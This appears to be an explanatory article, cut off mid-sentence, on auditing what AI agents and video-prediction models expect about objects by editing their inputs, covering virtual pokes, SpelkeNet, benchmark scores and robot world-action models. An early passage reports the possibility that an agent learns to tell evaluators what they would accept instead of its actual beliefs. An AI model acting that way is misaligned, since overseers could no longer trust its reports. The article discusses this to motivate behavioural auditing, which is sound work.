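# Auditing what AI agents believe about objects by editing their inputs

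## What it means to ask an agent "what if" by changing its input

Counterfactual probing tests what an AI system expects of the world. A tester runs the system on an input, changes one thing in it, runs the system again and compares the two outputs. Researchers have used the method on networks that predict video, where it can show which parts of a scene a network treats as one object. It is less clear whether the method works as well on agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal.

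Suppose a household robot is told to bring a tray with a mug on it to the sink. An auditor wants to know whether the robot expects the mug to move when it pulls the tray. Seeing the robot pull slowly isn't enough to tell, because it may pull every tray slowly. So the auditor feeds it the same camera image with the mug erased. If the arm now pulls faster, the mug made the difference. The auditor then puts the mug back into the image, this time on the table beside the tray. If the arm still pulls fast, the robot slows down for a mug on the tray but not for one beside it, which is some evidence that it expects the mug to move with the tray.

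Many robots accept spoken or written instructions, so the auditor could also ask the question in words, but the robot's answer might not be honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an agent that reports its own beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give whatever answer a human evaluator would accept as true. Editing the input lets the auditor infer the robot's expectation from its behaviour.

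### Editing the observation, the surroundings or the goal

An input-level intervention is a controlled change to what a system receives, with its weights and internal activations left alone. Some notation shows where such a change can enter. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes an agent's policy, the rule by which it turns observations and a goal into actions, as

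a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g)

Here a_t is the action at time t, h_t is the history of observations and actions up to that moment, and g is the task. The world has a state s_t, which produces the observation o_t. After the action, the world moves to a new state s_{t+1} with transition probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Editing the observation changes o_t, the newest entry in the history, but not the room itself. One example is erasing the mug from the camera image.

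Editing the surroundings changes the state itself or how it develops. The auditor can lift the mug off the tray or glue it down. Gluing it is very different from doctoring an image, because a glued mug looks exactly like a loose one and the robot has no reason to change its first action. The observations differ from those a loose mug would have produced only once the tray tilts and the mug stays put, and the auditor then learns how the robot responds to a surprise.

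Editing the goal changes g. The scene stays the same, but the instruction becomes "bring me the mug". If the mug is out of reach and the robot pulls the tray towards itself, it has acted as though the mug comes along with the tray.

In each case, the auditor hopes to learn about the robot's world model. Zhu notes that people apply this term to learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict observations and actions together, and that even a policy can contain a model of the world implicitly. For auditing, it is useful to define a world model broadly, as whatever in a system lets it predict how the world changes, particularly after an action. In some robots, the world model is a separate component that takes the history and a proposed action and returns a predicted next observation. An auditor can then enter the image and the action "pull" and see where the mug ends up in the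 prediction. Other robots output only motor commands, and any world model is implicit in the policy that produces them.

Some expectations concern the agent as much as the object. An affordance is what a particular agent can do with an object or place, given its body and skills. A gripper that opens to six centimetres cannot grasp a nine-centimetre-wide mug around the body, though it may be able to lift the mug by the handle. Asking whether a robot expects to be able to lift the mug therefore tests its beliefs about itself as well as about mugs, whereas asking whether it expects the mug to move tests its beliefs about mugs and trays.

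*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, describes an audit as a systematic examination in which a qualified party weighs evidence about an organisation's technology, records and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It separates evaluation, which measures or describes a system, from verification, which confirms a specific claim. A test with an erased mug is an evaluation, but it can serve verification if the manufacturer has claimed, say, that the robot handles loaded trays differently from empty ones. In a looser sense, an auditor is anyone who runs such tests, and most of the research on these tests comes from people who are auditors only in this sense.

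Auditors also differ in how much access they have to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes black-box access as the ability only to query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, which measure how the output would shift with small changes inside the network or at its input. Input-level interventions need only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the weakest form of access to a trained model and the least that any audit should have, and counts it an advantage that black-box tests do not depend on how the system works inside. Some input edits are harder on a robot. An auditor with a sealed robot in a kitchen can move the mug and change the instruction, but to erase the mug from the image they must intercept the image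 between the camera and the network.

### Two readings of "the agent believes X"

If the robot passes every test with the mug, an auditor might report that it believes the mug will move with the tray. That report can mean two different things, which Dennett contrasts in *True Believers*, a classic essay on how people explain one another. On one view, asking whether a person has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. There is a fact inside the person, and observers make better or worse guesses about it. On the other view, it is more like asking whether the person has style or talent, which depends on how observers can best interpret them.

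The interpretive reading has a precise version for AI. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, begin with a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. The description helps an observer predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in the bear's head. They then define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the agent's internal model. The robot's belief about the mug would look like this:

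P̂(mug moves | do(pull tray)) = 0.8

The hat means the probability belongs to the agent's model, which need not match the world. Bellot and colleagues add that their model represents the agent's decision-making only in a way that tracks its behaviour, and they make no claim about its actual architecture. A belief in this sense is one that an observer attributes to the system because it explains and predicts what the system does.

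More than one world model can fit an agent's past behavior. In an example from the same paper, a medical AI has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects patients. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on everything observed under either treatment but imply opposite treatment choices once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed value. An observer can't tell from any record of the AI's earlier work which model it will follow.

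On the other reading, a belief is a state inside the network that drives the behaviour. Philosophers call this family of views representationalism, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the judgement that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some form of it. It appeals partly because relying on interpretation alone can attribute beliefs too freely, and some versions of that approach would attribute them to a thermometer. Researchers look for such states with tools like activation probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the world from a network's activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets requirements for calling an internal pattern a belief, but grants that many accounts of belief need no internal representation.

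Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the same split through two philosophers of the 1970s. Donald Davidson allowed an interpreter to use only the facts about a subject's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts, including those about the brain. Chalmers reports that programmes like Davidson's have gradually fallen out of favour, and that AI researchers are better placed than Lewis was because they can know nearly everything about the computation they want to interpret. He also offers a way to discuss what machines represent without settling whether they have minds. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, yet it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. We can likewise describe what a robot "expects" without claiming that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

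The choice of reading affects what an auditor may infer. Suppose the robot pulls a tray more slowly when a mug is on it. If one internal state represents "the mug moves with the tray" and the robot uses it in all its planning, that state should also affect what the robot does when told to fetch the mug. If the robot has only learned to slow down when it sees mug-shaped patches above tray-shaped ones, its fetching may be unaffected. An attribution based on slow pulling therefore applies only to pulling, and the auditor has to test fetching separately.

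### Watching, intervening and "would have"

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Association is about whether A correlates with B, intervention is about whether changing A changes B, and a counterfactual is about whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next. The paper discusses changes to a network's activations, but the levels apply equally to changes in its input.

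A DeepMind experiment shows that observing agents can fail to reveal differences in what they have learned. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) placed two agents in a simulated T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A had trained only in mazes where sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right, while agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like agent A's, both looked competent. When the pill was on the left, each went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. When it was on the right, agent A went right with probability 0.987 and agent B with 0.996.

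Then the experimenters moved the pill without changing the floor. Agent B still found it with probability 0.996. Agent A's figures fell to 0.536 for the left and 0.473 for the right, about what a coin would manage. Agent A had been following the floor. The calculation behind its 0.536 uses Pearl's do-operator, which marks a value that the experimenter has set by hand:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

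T is the arm the agent chooses, R is the position of the pill and F is the floor. The sum weights each floor by how common it is overall. If we only observed the agent, we would weight each floor by how common it is when the pill is on the left, and in agent A's mazes that floor is always sand. Agent A almost always goes one way on sand and the other way on grass, so averaging over an even mixture of floors gives a probability near one half.

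Counterfactual questions are normally the hardest to answer, because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. With a fixed network, however, the auditor can restore the same input, weights and random numbers, change only the thing of interest and run the computation again. Déletang and colleagues did this for whole episodes, using a simulator that could rewind to a chosen moment and branch off from there. The answer holds for the case tested, but Joshi and colleagues stress that extending it to other inputs requires a further model of how the system behaves.

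Editing an agent's input reveals causes within its computation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give separate names to a feature of an object in the world and to the number plugged into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an edit changes the number and leaves the object alone. If an auditor paints coffee into the image of an empty mug and the robot slows down, the dark pixels caused the slowing. The actual mug is still empty, and the result is no evidence about whether coffee spills. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, make the related point that a model's response to a changed feature reveals a cause in the world only under extra conditions, which can fail when some features are unobserved. This limit doesn't matter to an auditor who wants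 to know only what the robot expects, but comparing that expectation with the world takes a separate step.

### The argument for extending the method to agents

The standard edit in video-prediction models is the virtual poke. The tester specifies that one small patch of a still image moves in a given direction, then sees what else the model predicts will move. The case for editing agents' inputs in a similar way rests on four premises. If all four hold, an auditor can use these edits to learn reliably what an agent believes about objects and about what it can do with them.

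1. **The edit causes the change in output.** Nothing else that matters may differ between the two runs. In software the auditor can fix the random numbers. In a kitchen the light shifts, the motors warm up and the tray never returns to quite the same spot.

2. **The change reflects what the model expects of the world, and is no artefact of the edit.** An erased mug may leave a smudge or a stray shadow, and the robot may be reacting to those. It may also read the edit differently from the auditor. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting agent that learns that its wind gauge has jammed; a capable agent stops trusting the reading "no wind" and infers the wind from its other measurements. A robot that saw a mug a moment ago and now sees none might likewise conclude that its camera has failed.

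3. **An agent's actions carry such expectations in readable form.** A video model puts out a picture of what it predicts, with the mug in it. A robot without a separate prediction component puts out motor commands. A slow pull fits an expectation that the mug would topple, but it also fits a general preference for gentle movement, or an arm that cannot go any faster.

4. **What the auditor reads in the test holds in use.** The tests covered one mug, one tray and a handful of edits. The owner has wine glasses, a wet tray and a cat, and wants to know what the robot will do with those.

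## Finding objects in a video-prediction model with virtual pokes

A video-prediction model takes a frame of video and predicts the next one. It is trained without labels showing where one object ends and another begins, so testers have to infer what it has learned about objects from its predictions. Virtual pokes are one way to do this. Because the prediction is a picture of the scene, or of the motion in it, people can compare it with the right answer. This makes video models good for testing the second premise, that a change in output reflects what the model expects and isn't an artefact of the edit.

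Pokes can find Spelke objects, which are named after the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, define a Spelke object as a collection of physical stuff that moves together in everyday interactions. They cite work by Spelke and others which found that babies at first group separate visual elements into an object only when the elements move together. Babies are almost a year old before they expect two stacked toys to be able to move separately.

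The definition does not depend on names or categories. A coffee cup is a Spelke object, and so is a gadget with no name, provided it moves as a unit. A logo printed on a bottle is not a Spelke object, because it cannot move without the bottle.

### Copying a patch into the next frame

Bear and colleagues call their method Counterfactual World Modeling. They trained a network on pairs of frames from real-world videos. It was given all of the first frame and about 1% of the second, and had to predict the rest. Over a quarter of a second or so, most of the new frame consists of chunks of the old one in slightly different places. The network can copy the appearance of things from the first frame, but it has to infer from the few visible patches how everything has moved. In a clip of a horse and rider, one patch of background was enough for the network to work out how the camera had panned, and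 a second patch was enough to work out where the horse had moved.

If a couple of patches can settle how a scene has moved, a made-up patch can make the network predict a movement that never happened. With the tray and mug from the first section, a test would go like this:

1. Pick a small patch on the tray.
2. Make a second frame that is blank except for a copy of that patch, shifted slightly to the right.
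3. Give the network the original image and the mostly blank frame, and let it fill in the rest.
4. Estimate the optical flow between the original and the completed frame, which is how far and in what direction each pixel has moved.
5. Count every pixel that has moved as part of the same object as the patch.

If the mug has shifted along with the tray, the test treats the two as one object.

Bear and colleagues found that moving a single patch often moved a whole object with it, even though the network was trained without labels. They supported this with example images and described several ways the test can fail. A shifted patch might mean that the camera had turned, so that everything should move. To rule this out, they trained a version of the network on both video and motion-sensor data, and specified that the viewer's head was still. Pokes to low-contrast patches and physically impossible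 movements tended to produce no meaningful result, so they combined many pokes of different sizes and directions.

Objects that touch are harder to separate. If a mug stands on a tray, moving a single patch doesn't determine whether both should move. For such cases, the researchers added "stop" patches, which are copied into the second frame at their original position to show that something has stayed where it was. This ambiguity gets worse as the network improves, because people who move a tray usually move the mug on it too, and an accurate predictor should allow for that.

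The size of an edit matters too. Bear and colleagues discuss this for a related test, in which they paint a small mark on a surface and see where it turns up in the next frame. If the mark is too strong it looks fake, and if it is too weak the network may fail to carry it along. Their remedy is to take the limit of ever smaller edits, which turns the comparison into a derivative. For objects, the corresponding quantity is

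affinity(i, j) = ∂ Flow(j) / ∂ y_i

The affinity between points i and j is the change in predicted motion at j per unit of change at i in the second frame, y. Two points with high affinity tend to move together. Calculating this derivative directly requires gradients, so a tester with only black-box access has to use pokes of a finite size instead.

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) describes two remaining faults. One is that the copied pixels don't adapt to their new position. A real mug gets brighter as it moves towards a window and may pass behind a jug on the way, but the copied patch keeps its old shading and covers whatever was there before. The network then has to complete a frame around a fragment that is very unlikely to occur in a real video, and its predictions get worse.

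The other fault is that the network predicts only one outcome. If the tester pokes a person's hand, the hand might move by itself, or the whole person might move with it. A network trained to minimise its average pixel error does best by blending the two outcomes, which produces a blur. The flow estimator then finds motion spread over a wide area, and neighbouring objects merge into one. Even if the network had learned that hands can move on their own, the test would not show it.

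### Poking with motion instead of pixels

Venkatesh and colleagues, from the same Stanford group, built SpelkeNet to deal with both faults. It is a transformer with 7 billion parameters that predicts one token after another, much like a language model. Some tokens stand for small patches of an image and others for patches of optical flow. A pointer token in front of each gives its location, so the network can fill in the patches in any order. The training data included about 7,000 hours of varied internet video and the flow between frames, which an existing estimator calculated.

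To poke an object, the tester now adds one flow token to the input, meaning "the patch at location k moves by f". Nobody has to invent any pixels. The full input is

[image] + [camera motion = 0] + [location k, flow f]

and the network predicts the flow everywhere else. This is possible because the network's input format has room for such a token. Venkatesh and colleagues note that diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, need information about the whole picture at once, which makes a local poke hard to apply.

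The zero in the middle specifies that the camera is still. Without it, the patch could have moved because something pushed the object or because the camera turned, and the network's prediction may mix the two. The need for this token shows that a poke specifies a patch's movement but not its cause. The network predicts whatever usually goes with such a movement. If a mug moves, for example, someone may have picked up the tray under it. The camera token rules out camera movement but leaves other explanations open. Bear and colleagues observe that inanimate objects seldom move by themselves and that something like a hand usually moves them, so after a poke to a mug, the network might well predict that a nearby hand moves too.

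Before poking anything, the tester needs to know where a poke makes sense. SpelkeNet gives a probability to every possible flow token at every location. Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for real movement gives a motion map:

M(u) = Σ_{j : |v_j| > τ} D_u(j)

D_u(j) is the probability of flow token j at location u, v_j is the average movement the token represents, and τ is the smallest movement that counts. Cups tend to score high, while walls and sky tend to score low.

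Venkatesh and colleagues call this a motion affordance map, but it does not depend on any particular agent's body or strength. It also covers things that move by themselves. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a closely related model and found higher values on a dog's head and tail than on its torso. The map shows what is likely to move next, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide to what would move if pushed.

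The tester then picks a point with a high value and pokes it in several directions. For each poke f_r, the network's predictions give an expected-displacement map, which is the probability-weighted average movement at each location:

E_r(u) = Σ_j D_u(j | f_r) · v_j

There are two ways to get this map. The quick way reads off the probabilities at all locations in one pass. It treats each location independently, so an upper arm may go one way and the hand another. The slow way fills in the flow patch by patch, basing each new patch on those already there, and averages several such completions. The hand may move alone in one completion, and the whole person may move in the next. Each completion is sharp before the averaging, and the tester can inspect them one at a time. Venkatesh and colleagues found the slow way more effective, especially for people and soft objects, though it takes more computation.

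The last step compares each location's movement with the poke:

S(u) = (1/R) Σ_r f_r · E_r(u)

R is the number of pokes, and the dot between f_r and E_r(u) is the dot product, which is large and positive when two movements point the same way. Suppose the tester pokes the tray 10 pixels to the right and then 10 pixels to the left. If another part of the tray moves 9 pixels right and then 9 left, the product is 90 both times, so the average is 90. If a curtain in the background drifts 4 pixels to the right both times, its products are 40 and −40, which average to zero. SpelkeNet's predictions do contain stray movement like the curtain's, and Venkatesh and colleagues rely on the averaging to suppress it. The pokes in effect act as controls for one another, so there is no need to subtract a run without a poke.

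Finally, a standard procedure called Otsu's method picks a cut-off that splits the scores into a high and a low group, and the high group is the object. The split loses some information. If the mug moved with the tray in half of the completions, it would score about 45 in the example above, and whether it counted as part of the object would depend on the scores in the rest of the image. An auditor who wants to know how strongly a model predicts that the mug will move would do better to keep the scores.

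### How well the results match human labels

Venkatesh and colleagues made SpelkeBench to score the method. They started with a collection of internet images that people had already divided into labelled segments, and removed background such as sky and ground, along with things that don't move in practice, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They chose 500 varied images from what was left and drew segments by hand on 50 more from a robotics collection. The labels record what people think would move, because nobody pushed any of these objects.

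In the main test, the program receives one point on an object and must segment the whole object. SpelkeNet poked each point in 8 directions and completed the flow 3 times per direction, giving 24 completions per object. The older copied-patch method used the same set-up. The main comparison was with SAM2, a leading segmentation model trained on human-labelled images. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and labelled segments, divided by the total area they cover together. Recall is the fraction of labelled segments that the program finds, averaged over a range of thresholds for how closely the segments must match.

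| | Overlap, point given | Recall, point given | Overlap, automatic | Recall, automatic | Precision, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| SAM2 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Copied patch (2023) | 0.48 | 0.33 | – | – | – |

When given a point, SpelkeNet does better than both SAM2 and the older poking method. I would not read too much into its lead over SAM2, which learned a different definition of a segment and often returns a printed design or a patch of skin. Its lead over the older poking method is more informative, because both methods look for the same kind of object. The older method's overlap was no better than the 0.50 obtained by thresholding the attention maps of DINOv1, a network that learns from still images and gets no poke. These maps show how strongly the network relates parts of an image to one another.

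In the automatic test, the program receives no points in the image and has to find every object in the scene. SpelkeNet uses the motion map to choose where to poke and records how every pixel moves in each completion. A clustering procedure then groups pixels that moved similarly across the completions. SAM2 scores clearly higher on overlap and recall, partly because it cuts the image into many pieces, one of which usually fits. Its precision, the fraction of its pieces that match a labelled object, is only 0.11. SpelkeNet has a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.38 compared with 0.17 for SAM2.

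SpelkeNet's overlap is 0.11 lower in the automatic test than when it is given a point. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts an object the program misses entirely as zero. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to badly chosen poke points and to the clustering, neither of which is a fault in what the network has learned about objects.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on labels of what would move. When a user asks an image-editing program to move or turn an object, the program needs a segment marking which pixels to shift. The researchers gave four of these programs segments from either SpelkeNet or SAM, and compared the edited images with pictures of the correct result for 100 real scenes. SpelkeNet's segments put the object closer to the right place with all four. With the best program, the overlap between the object's edited and true positions was 0.78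 for SpelkeNet and 0.63 for SAM.

Some further findings come only from examples. When the researchers poked an object at the bottom of a stack, the segment included everything that object was holding up. Movement spread evenly across rigid things such as laptops and cardboard boxes, but stayed near the poke on cloth and plastic covers. If these results hold more widely, pokes could show how support and stiffness affect a model's predictions, which would help the auditor with the tray.

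The support examples suggest that the scores may penalize correct predictions. If the labels mark a tray and the mug on it as two objects, a model that correctly predicts that they move together will score lower because it returns both.

### Changing the probe on newer models

Later work from the same group shows how much the results depend on the way a tester pokes a network and reads its output. Kotar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict video frames and tested it with copied patches. They then continued the training with optical flow added to the data and tested the model again with flow tokens. Overlap on SpelkeBench rose from 0.58 to 0.65, and recall from 0.43 to 0.54.

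The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poke, because the extra training may also have improved the model. The reporting is also confusing. The paper's table calls this automatic segmentation, but its figures for SAM and DINOv2 match those that Venkatesh and colleagues obtained by supplying a point, and the text gives 0.57 where the table gives 0.65. Still, copied patches scored 0.58 here and 0.48 in the 2023 system, so blurred predictions probably caused much of the old method's trouble.

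When Kotar and colleagues moved an object by copying a patch and measured which pixels changed, the model sometimes moved the object's shadow too, so the shadow was included in the segment. The model was right to move the shadow, but the test wrongly treated every change in the image as movement of the object. When the researchers used flow tokens for both the poke and the answer, the segment no longer included the shadow. They could also isolate shadows by subtracting one result from the other.

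They also use pokes to find out which object depends on which. The tester pokes object A and measures the probability that object B moves, then pokes B and measures the probability that A moves. For the tray and mug, the two results should differ, because a mug usually moves with its tray but can be moved without it. A single segment containing both objects would not show this. In the same demonstration, they remove an object by giving it a flow large enough to carry it out of the frame. The more common technique, inpainting, fills the gap with newly generated pixels and can put something unrealistic in the object's place. Moving the object out of the frame would be one way to avoid the smudge that an erased mug might leave, at least in a model that accepts flow as an input.

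*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about readouts by replacing the poke with a written command to move an object in a simulated home and asking models to predict the resulting flow. The simulator calculates the true flow, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what would move. A prediction counts as correct if its error on the moving pixels is at most 40% of the true movement.

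One of the models was Ψ-0.6, a descendant of Kotar and colleagues' system. With its default method of generating an answer, it got 10.8% right. Liu and colleagues then had it fill in the patches most likely to move first, and increased the command's influence on its predictions. The score rose to 52.1% without any further training. Anyone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model knew very little about how objects move. After training on the simulated scenes, the model scored 36.0% with the default method and 61.7% with the other, so the choice of method still mattered a good deal.

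The higher figure isn't a pure measure of the model's expectations either, because turning up the influence of the command pushes the prediction further than the model's own probabilities would take it. The model might predict something different without that help. The benchmark is also narrower than the example of a tray with a mug on it, because each command slides a single object without turning or bending it.

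A predicted picture can also leave out things that the network can use. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Ψ-0.6 on questions about scenes after an imagined movement. It got 55.7% right when it answered directly and 50.7% when it first generated the new scene and answered from that. Accuracy fell most on questions about distances between several objects. In one case the coloured dot that marked a garbage can was missing from the generated image, so a question about it no longer referred to anything.

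### Whether a bad answer comes from the model or the probe

A SpelkeBench score depends on both what the model has learned about which things move together and how well the poke reveals it. When a segment matches the label, both have probably worked, because a segment is unlikely to match the outline of a mug by chance. A mismatch could mean that the model has learned the wrong grouping, or that it has learned the right one but the poke failed to reveal it.

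A tester can make some progress by keeping the weights fixed and changing the probe. If the answer changes, at least one of the probes was distorting it. Results from these models suggest that this happens often. Ψ-0.6 went from 10.8% to 52.1% when its method of generating answers changed, and SpelkeNet did worse when it chose its own poke points. An answer that stays the same across poke directions, random completions and kinds of edit is more likely to reflect the model, although all the probes could share a fault.

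For prediction models, then, the second premise holds under certain conditions. The edit should take a form the network was trained on, as flow tokens do and pasted pixels often don't. The tester should use several pokes and completions, and should first try the method on scenes with known answers. A single poke meets at most the first of these conditions, so if it doesn't move the mug, that is weak evidence that the model expects the mug to stay.

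Researchers can compare this model's predictions with known answers. The model outputs its prediction about the scene directly, so they don't have to infer it. The known answers come from people, who mark what would move together in a photograph, or from a simulator, which calculates it.

This kind of checking is least able to confirm the false expectations that auditors particularly care about, such as a model's expectation that mugs stick to trays. A label can't show whether a wrong prediction reflects the model's own mistake. Researchers could test this more directly by training a network on doctored videos in which mugs never slide, then seeing whether pokes reveal that expectation. The DeepMind team with the T-shaped maze chose what each agent trained on, so they knew in advance which one should follow the floor. The scores for virtual pokes come from ordinary scenes, so they are better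 evidence that the method can recover a model's correct expectations than its mistakes.

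## Agents that contain a separate prediction model

Some robots contain a model that predicts what will happen as they act, and an auditor can read its predictions much as researchers read the output of a video model like SpelkeNet. But the auditor wants to learn about the whole robot, and the predictor is only one part of it. Suppose the predicted video shows a mug falling over during a fast pull, and the robot pulls slowly. The prediction explains the robot's caution only if it led the robot to pull slowly. If the robot would have pulled slowly anyway, the video shows only the predictor's output.

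### How a prediction can lead to an action

A model-based planner considers several possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and carries out the one with the best prediction:

a_t = argmax_a V(ô(h_t, a), g)

Here ô(h_t, a) is the observation the planner predicts after action a, V scores how well that outcome serves the task g, and argmax selects the action with the highest score. In the tray example, the planner might compare a slow pull with a fast one, predict that the mug would fall in the fast pull, and choose the slow one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives Cosmos Policy as an example of a system that uses predictions to evaluate candidate actions.

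In a planner, a wrong prediction can directly cause a wrong action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) shows this for predictors that output a compressed description of the scene instead of a picture. The experimenters took a recorded action and its outcome, treated the outcome as the goal, and compared the recorded action with slightly different ones. Sometimes the predictor's output for an alternative was closer to the goal than its output for the recorded action, but the alternative ended up further from the goal when they carried it out. An auditor can learn something about what the planner will do by probing its predictor for such errors.

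World-action models output a predicted future and the actions to take. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, describe two main types. A joint-prediction model generates the future and the actions together:

p(ô, a | h_t, g)

An inverse-dynamics model splits the problem into two steps:

p(ô | h_t, g) · p(a | h_t, ô)

It first predicts a future from the history and the task, then works out which actions would bring that future about.

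In both types, the predicted future depends on the instruction, so it is partly a plan. A network that learned from successful demonstrations may show the mug arriving safely at the sink because that is how the task is supposed to end. *Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the predicted video as a proposal that the robot's actions may or may not achieve. An auditor who reads it as a forecast could wrongly attribute an expectation about mugs to the robot.

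### Putting an edited input to the predictor

The clearest case is a predictor that accepts an action as input. The auditor can keep the image fixed and compare "pull" with "stay still", or keep the action fixed and edit the image to move the mug from the tray to the table. If the mug moves in 40 of 50 sampled predictions after "pull", the predictor's probability of movement, P̂(mug moves | do(pull tray)), is about 0.8. Unlike a virtual poke, this test specifies what causes the movement.

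The estimate can still be misleading if the predictor learned from recordings in which actions were correlated with scenes. If the recorded robots pulled slowly only when a tray was loaded, the predictor might treat a slow pull as a sign that something is on the tray. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a world-action model, makes the general point that a model may imitate common actions without understanding their consequences. The paper lists tests with alternative actions as future work.

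Many world-action models choose the action themselves, so the auditor can edit only the image or the instruction, and the edit may change the action as well as the predicted future. Some systems can either generate video and actions jointly or simulate the results of actions that a user supplies. The τ₀ world model can do both, according to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

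### Do predictions change correctly when the input changes?

In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested nine general video generators that take an image and a text prompt. They wrote 319 pairs of prompts and matched each pair to a real frame from a driving or robot dataset, captured just before an action begins. The prompts in a pair differ in one physical variable. In one pair, a car drives alongside a van and then either accelerates or brakes hard. Neither prompt specifies which vehicle ends up ahead, so the model has to predict this.

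An AI judge checked four things about each pair of videos: whether the actions differed as described, whether the motion started the same and then diverged plausibly, whether the backgrounds matched, and whether the final states differed in the right direction. The main score is the average of the four pass rates. The best model, Grok Imagine, scored 51.7%, and its pass rate for final states was 45.1%. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%.

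Models did best when the change was easy to see. Averaged across models, the final states differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that varied the force or extent of an action, 14.2% of pairs that varied surface friction, and 7.4% of pairs that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues point out that a light cup and a heavy block can look identical in the first frame, and suggest that models respond more to visual cues than to hidden physical properties. If so, comparing such a model's predictions for a full and an empty mug may reveal little when the contents are out of sight.

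A low score doesn't always mean that a model has the wrong expectation, because many of the videos didn't show the action in the prompt. Even Grok Imagine showed it in only 69.2% of individual videos. Cai and colleagues also report that, among the 314 pairs in which both videos passed every individual check, only 8.3% failed to show the correct difference between final states. Those may be the easier cases, but the figure suggests that many of the failures occur because the models don't follow the prompt. The comparison is also noisy, because each prompt produced only one video. Even the most consistent model kept the backgrounds alike in only about three quarters of the pairs, so the first premise, that nothing else relevant differs between the runs, often failed.

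Robot predictors usually take motor commands instead of text, which makes the edit more precise. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-source models of this kind on more than 18,000 cases. It gave each model a starting image and a series of commands, and ran the same commands in a physics simulator to get the right answer. In a good prediction, the arm must move as commanded and objects must respond to how the arm actually moves.

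One test changes a command by a small or a large amount and measures how much the predicted video changes:

r = D(original, small change) / D(original, large change)

D is the average squared pixel difference between two videos. If the ratio is 0.25 in the simulator, it should be about 0.25 in the model too. Using a ratio avoids penalising a model simply because its video is blurry. The models tended to underreact. In a case study on stacking cubes, the task began to fail at a change of 0.05 in the simulator, 0.374 in LingBot-VA's predictions and 1.78 in Cosmos-3-Nano's. A planner using either model could choose a command that would drop the cube, because the model still predicts success.

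In another test, Co and colleagues gave the models commands borrowed from a different task. All six models reproduced the borrowed motion less accurately the more it differed from what the arm usually does in that scene. The researchers suggest that the models fall back on familiar movements. With the tray, a predictor might show the usual careful pull even when the auditor commands a jerk. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in driving models that predict which parts of the surrounding space will be filled. These models respond when a tester substitutes a different route, but their predictions become less accurate as the route departs from those in training.

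The most relevant test for beliefs about objects uses commands that never make the robot touch the object, so the object should stay still. The average score across models and simulators was 75.0 out of 100 when the scene contained distracting objects and 54.5 when the object was close to the arm's path. It fell to 38.6 when the scene looked like contact but the commands didn't produce any. An auditor who sees the mug move in a prediction should therefore also try a pull that misses the tray. If the mug still moves, the model may have learned only that mugs usually move when a robot arm is nearby.

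When there was contact, the models often predicted the wrong kind of interaction. Co and colleagues checked whether each video showed the correct type out of eight, such as pushing, pulling or knocking over. The models' average scores ranged from 17.7% to 21.8%. A newer model, *PrimeSim* (2026), scored 37.1 on this test in the LIBERO simulator, where the best of the original six had scored 25.0.

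### Agreement between the predicted future and the action

A robot's predictions may not guide its actions, even if the predictions are accurate and the actions match them. In 2026, several groups measured how well actions match predictions, but they compared different things.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) compares a model's action with the video the model predicts. A separate network infers from the video how the arm moved, and the score is high if this matches the model's action. The method tests only whether the two outputs agree, so the predicted future may still not happen. Co and colleagues gave a network of this type correct videos from a simulator, and its error was 5.6 times as high for commands borrowed from another task as for expert commands. Low agreement on an unusual action may therefore come from errors by the separate network.

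Ruan and colleagues compared the predicted future with what happened when the robot carried out the action, in simulation. Their consistency score is

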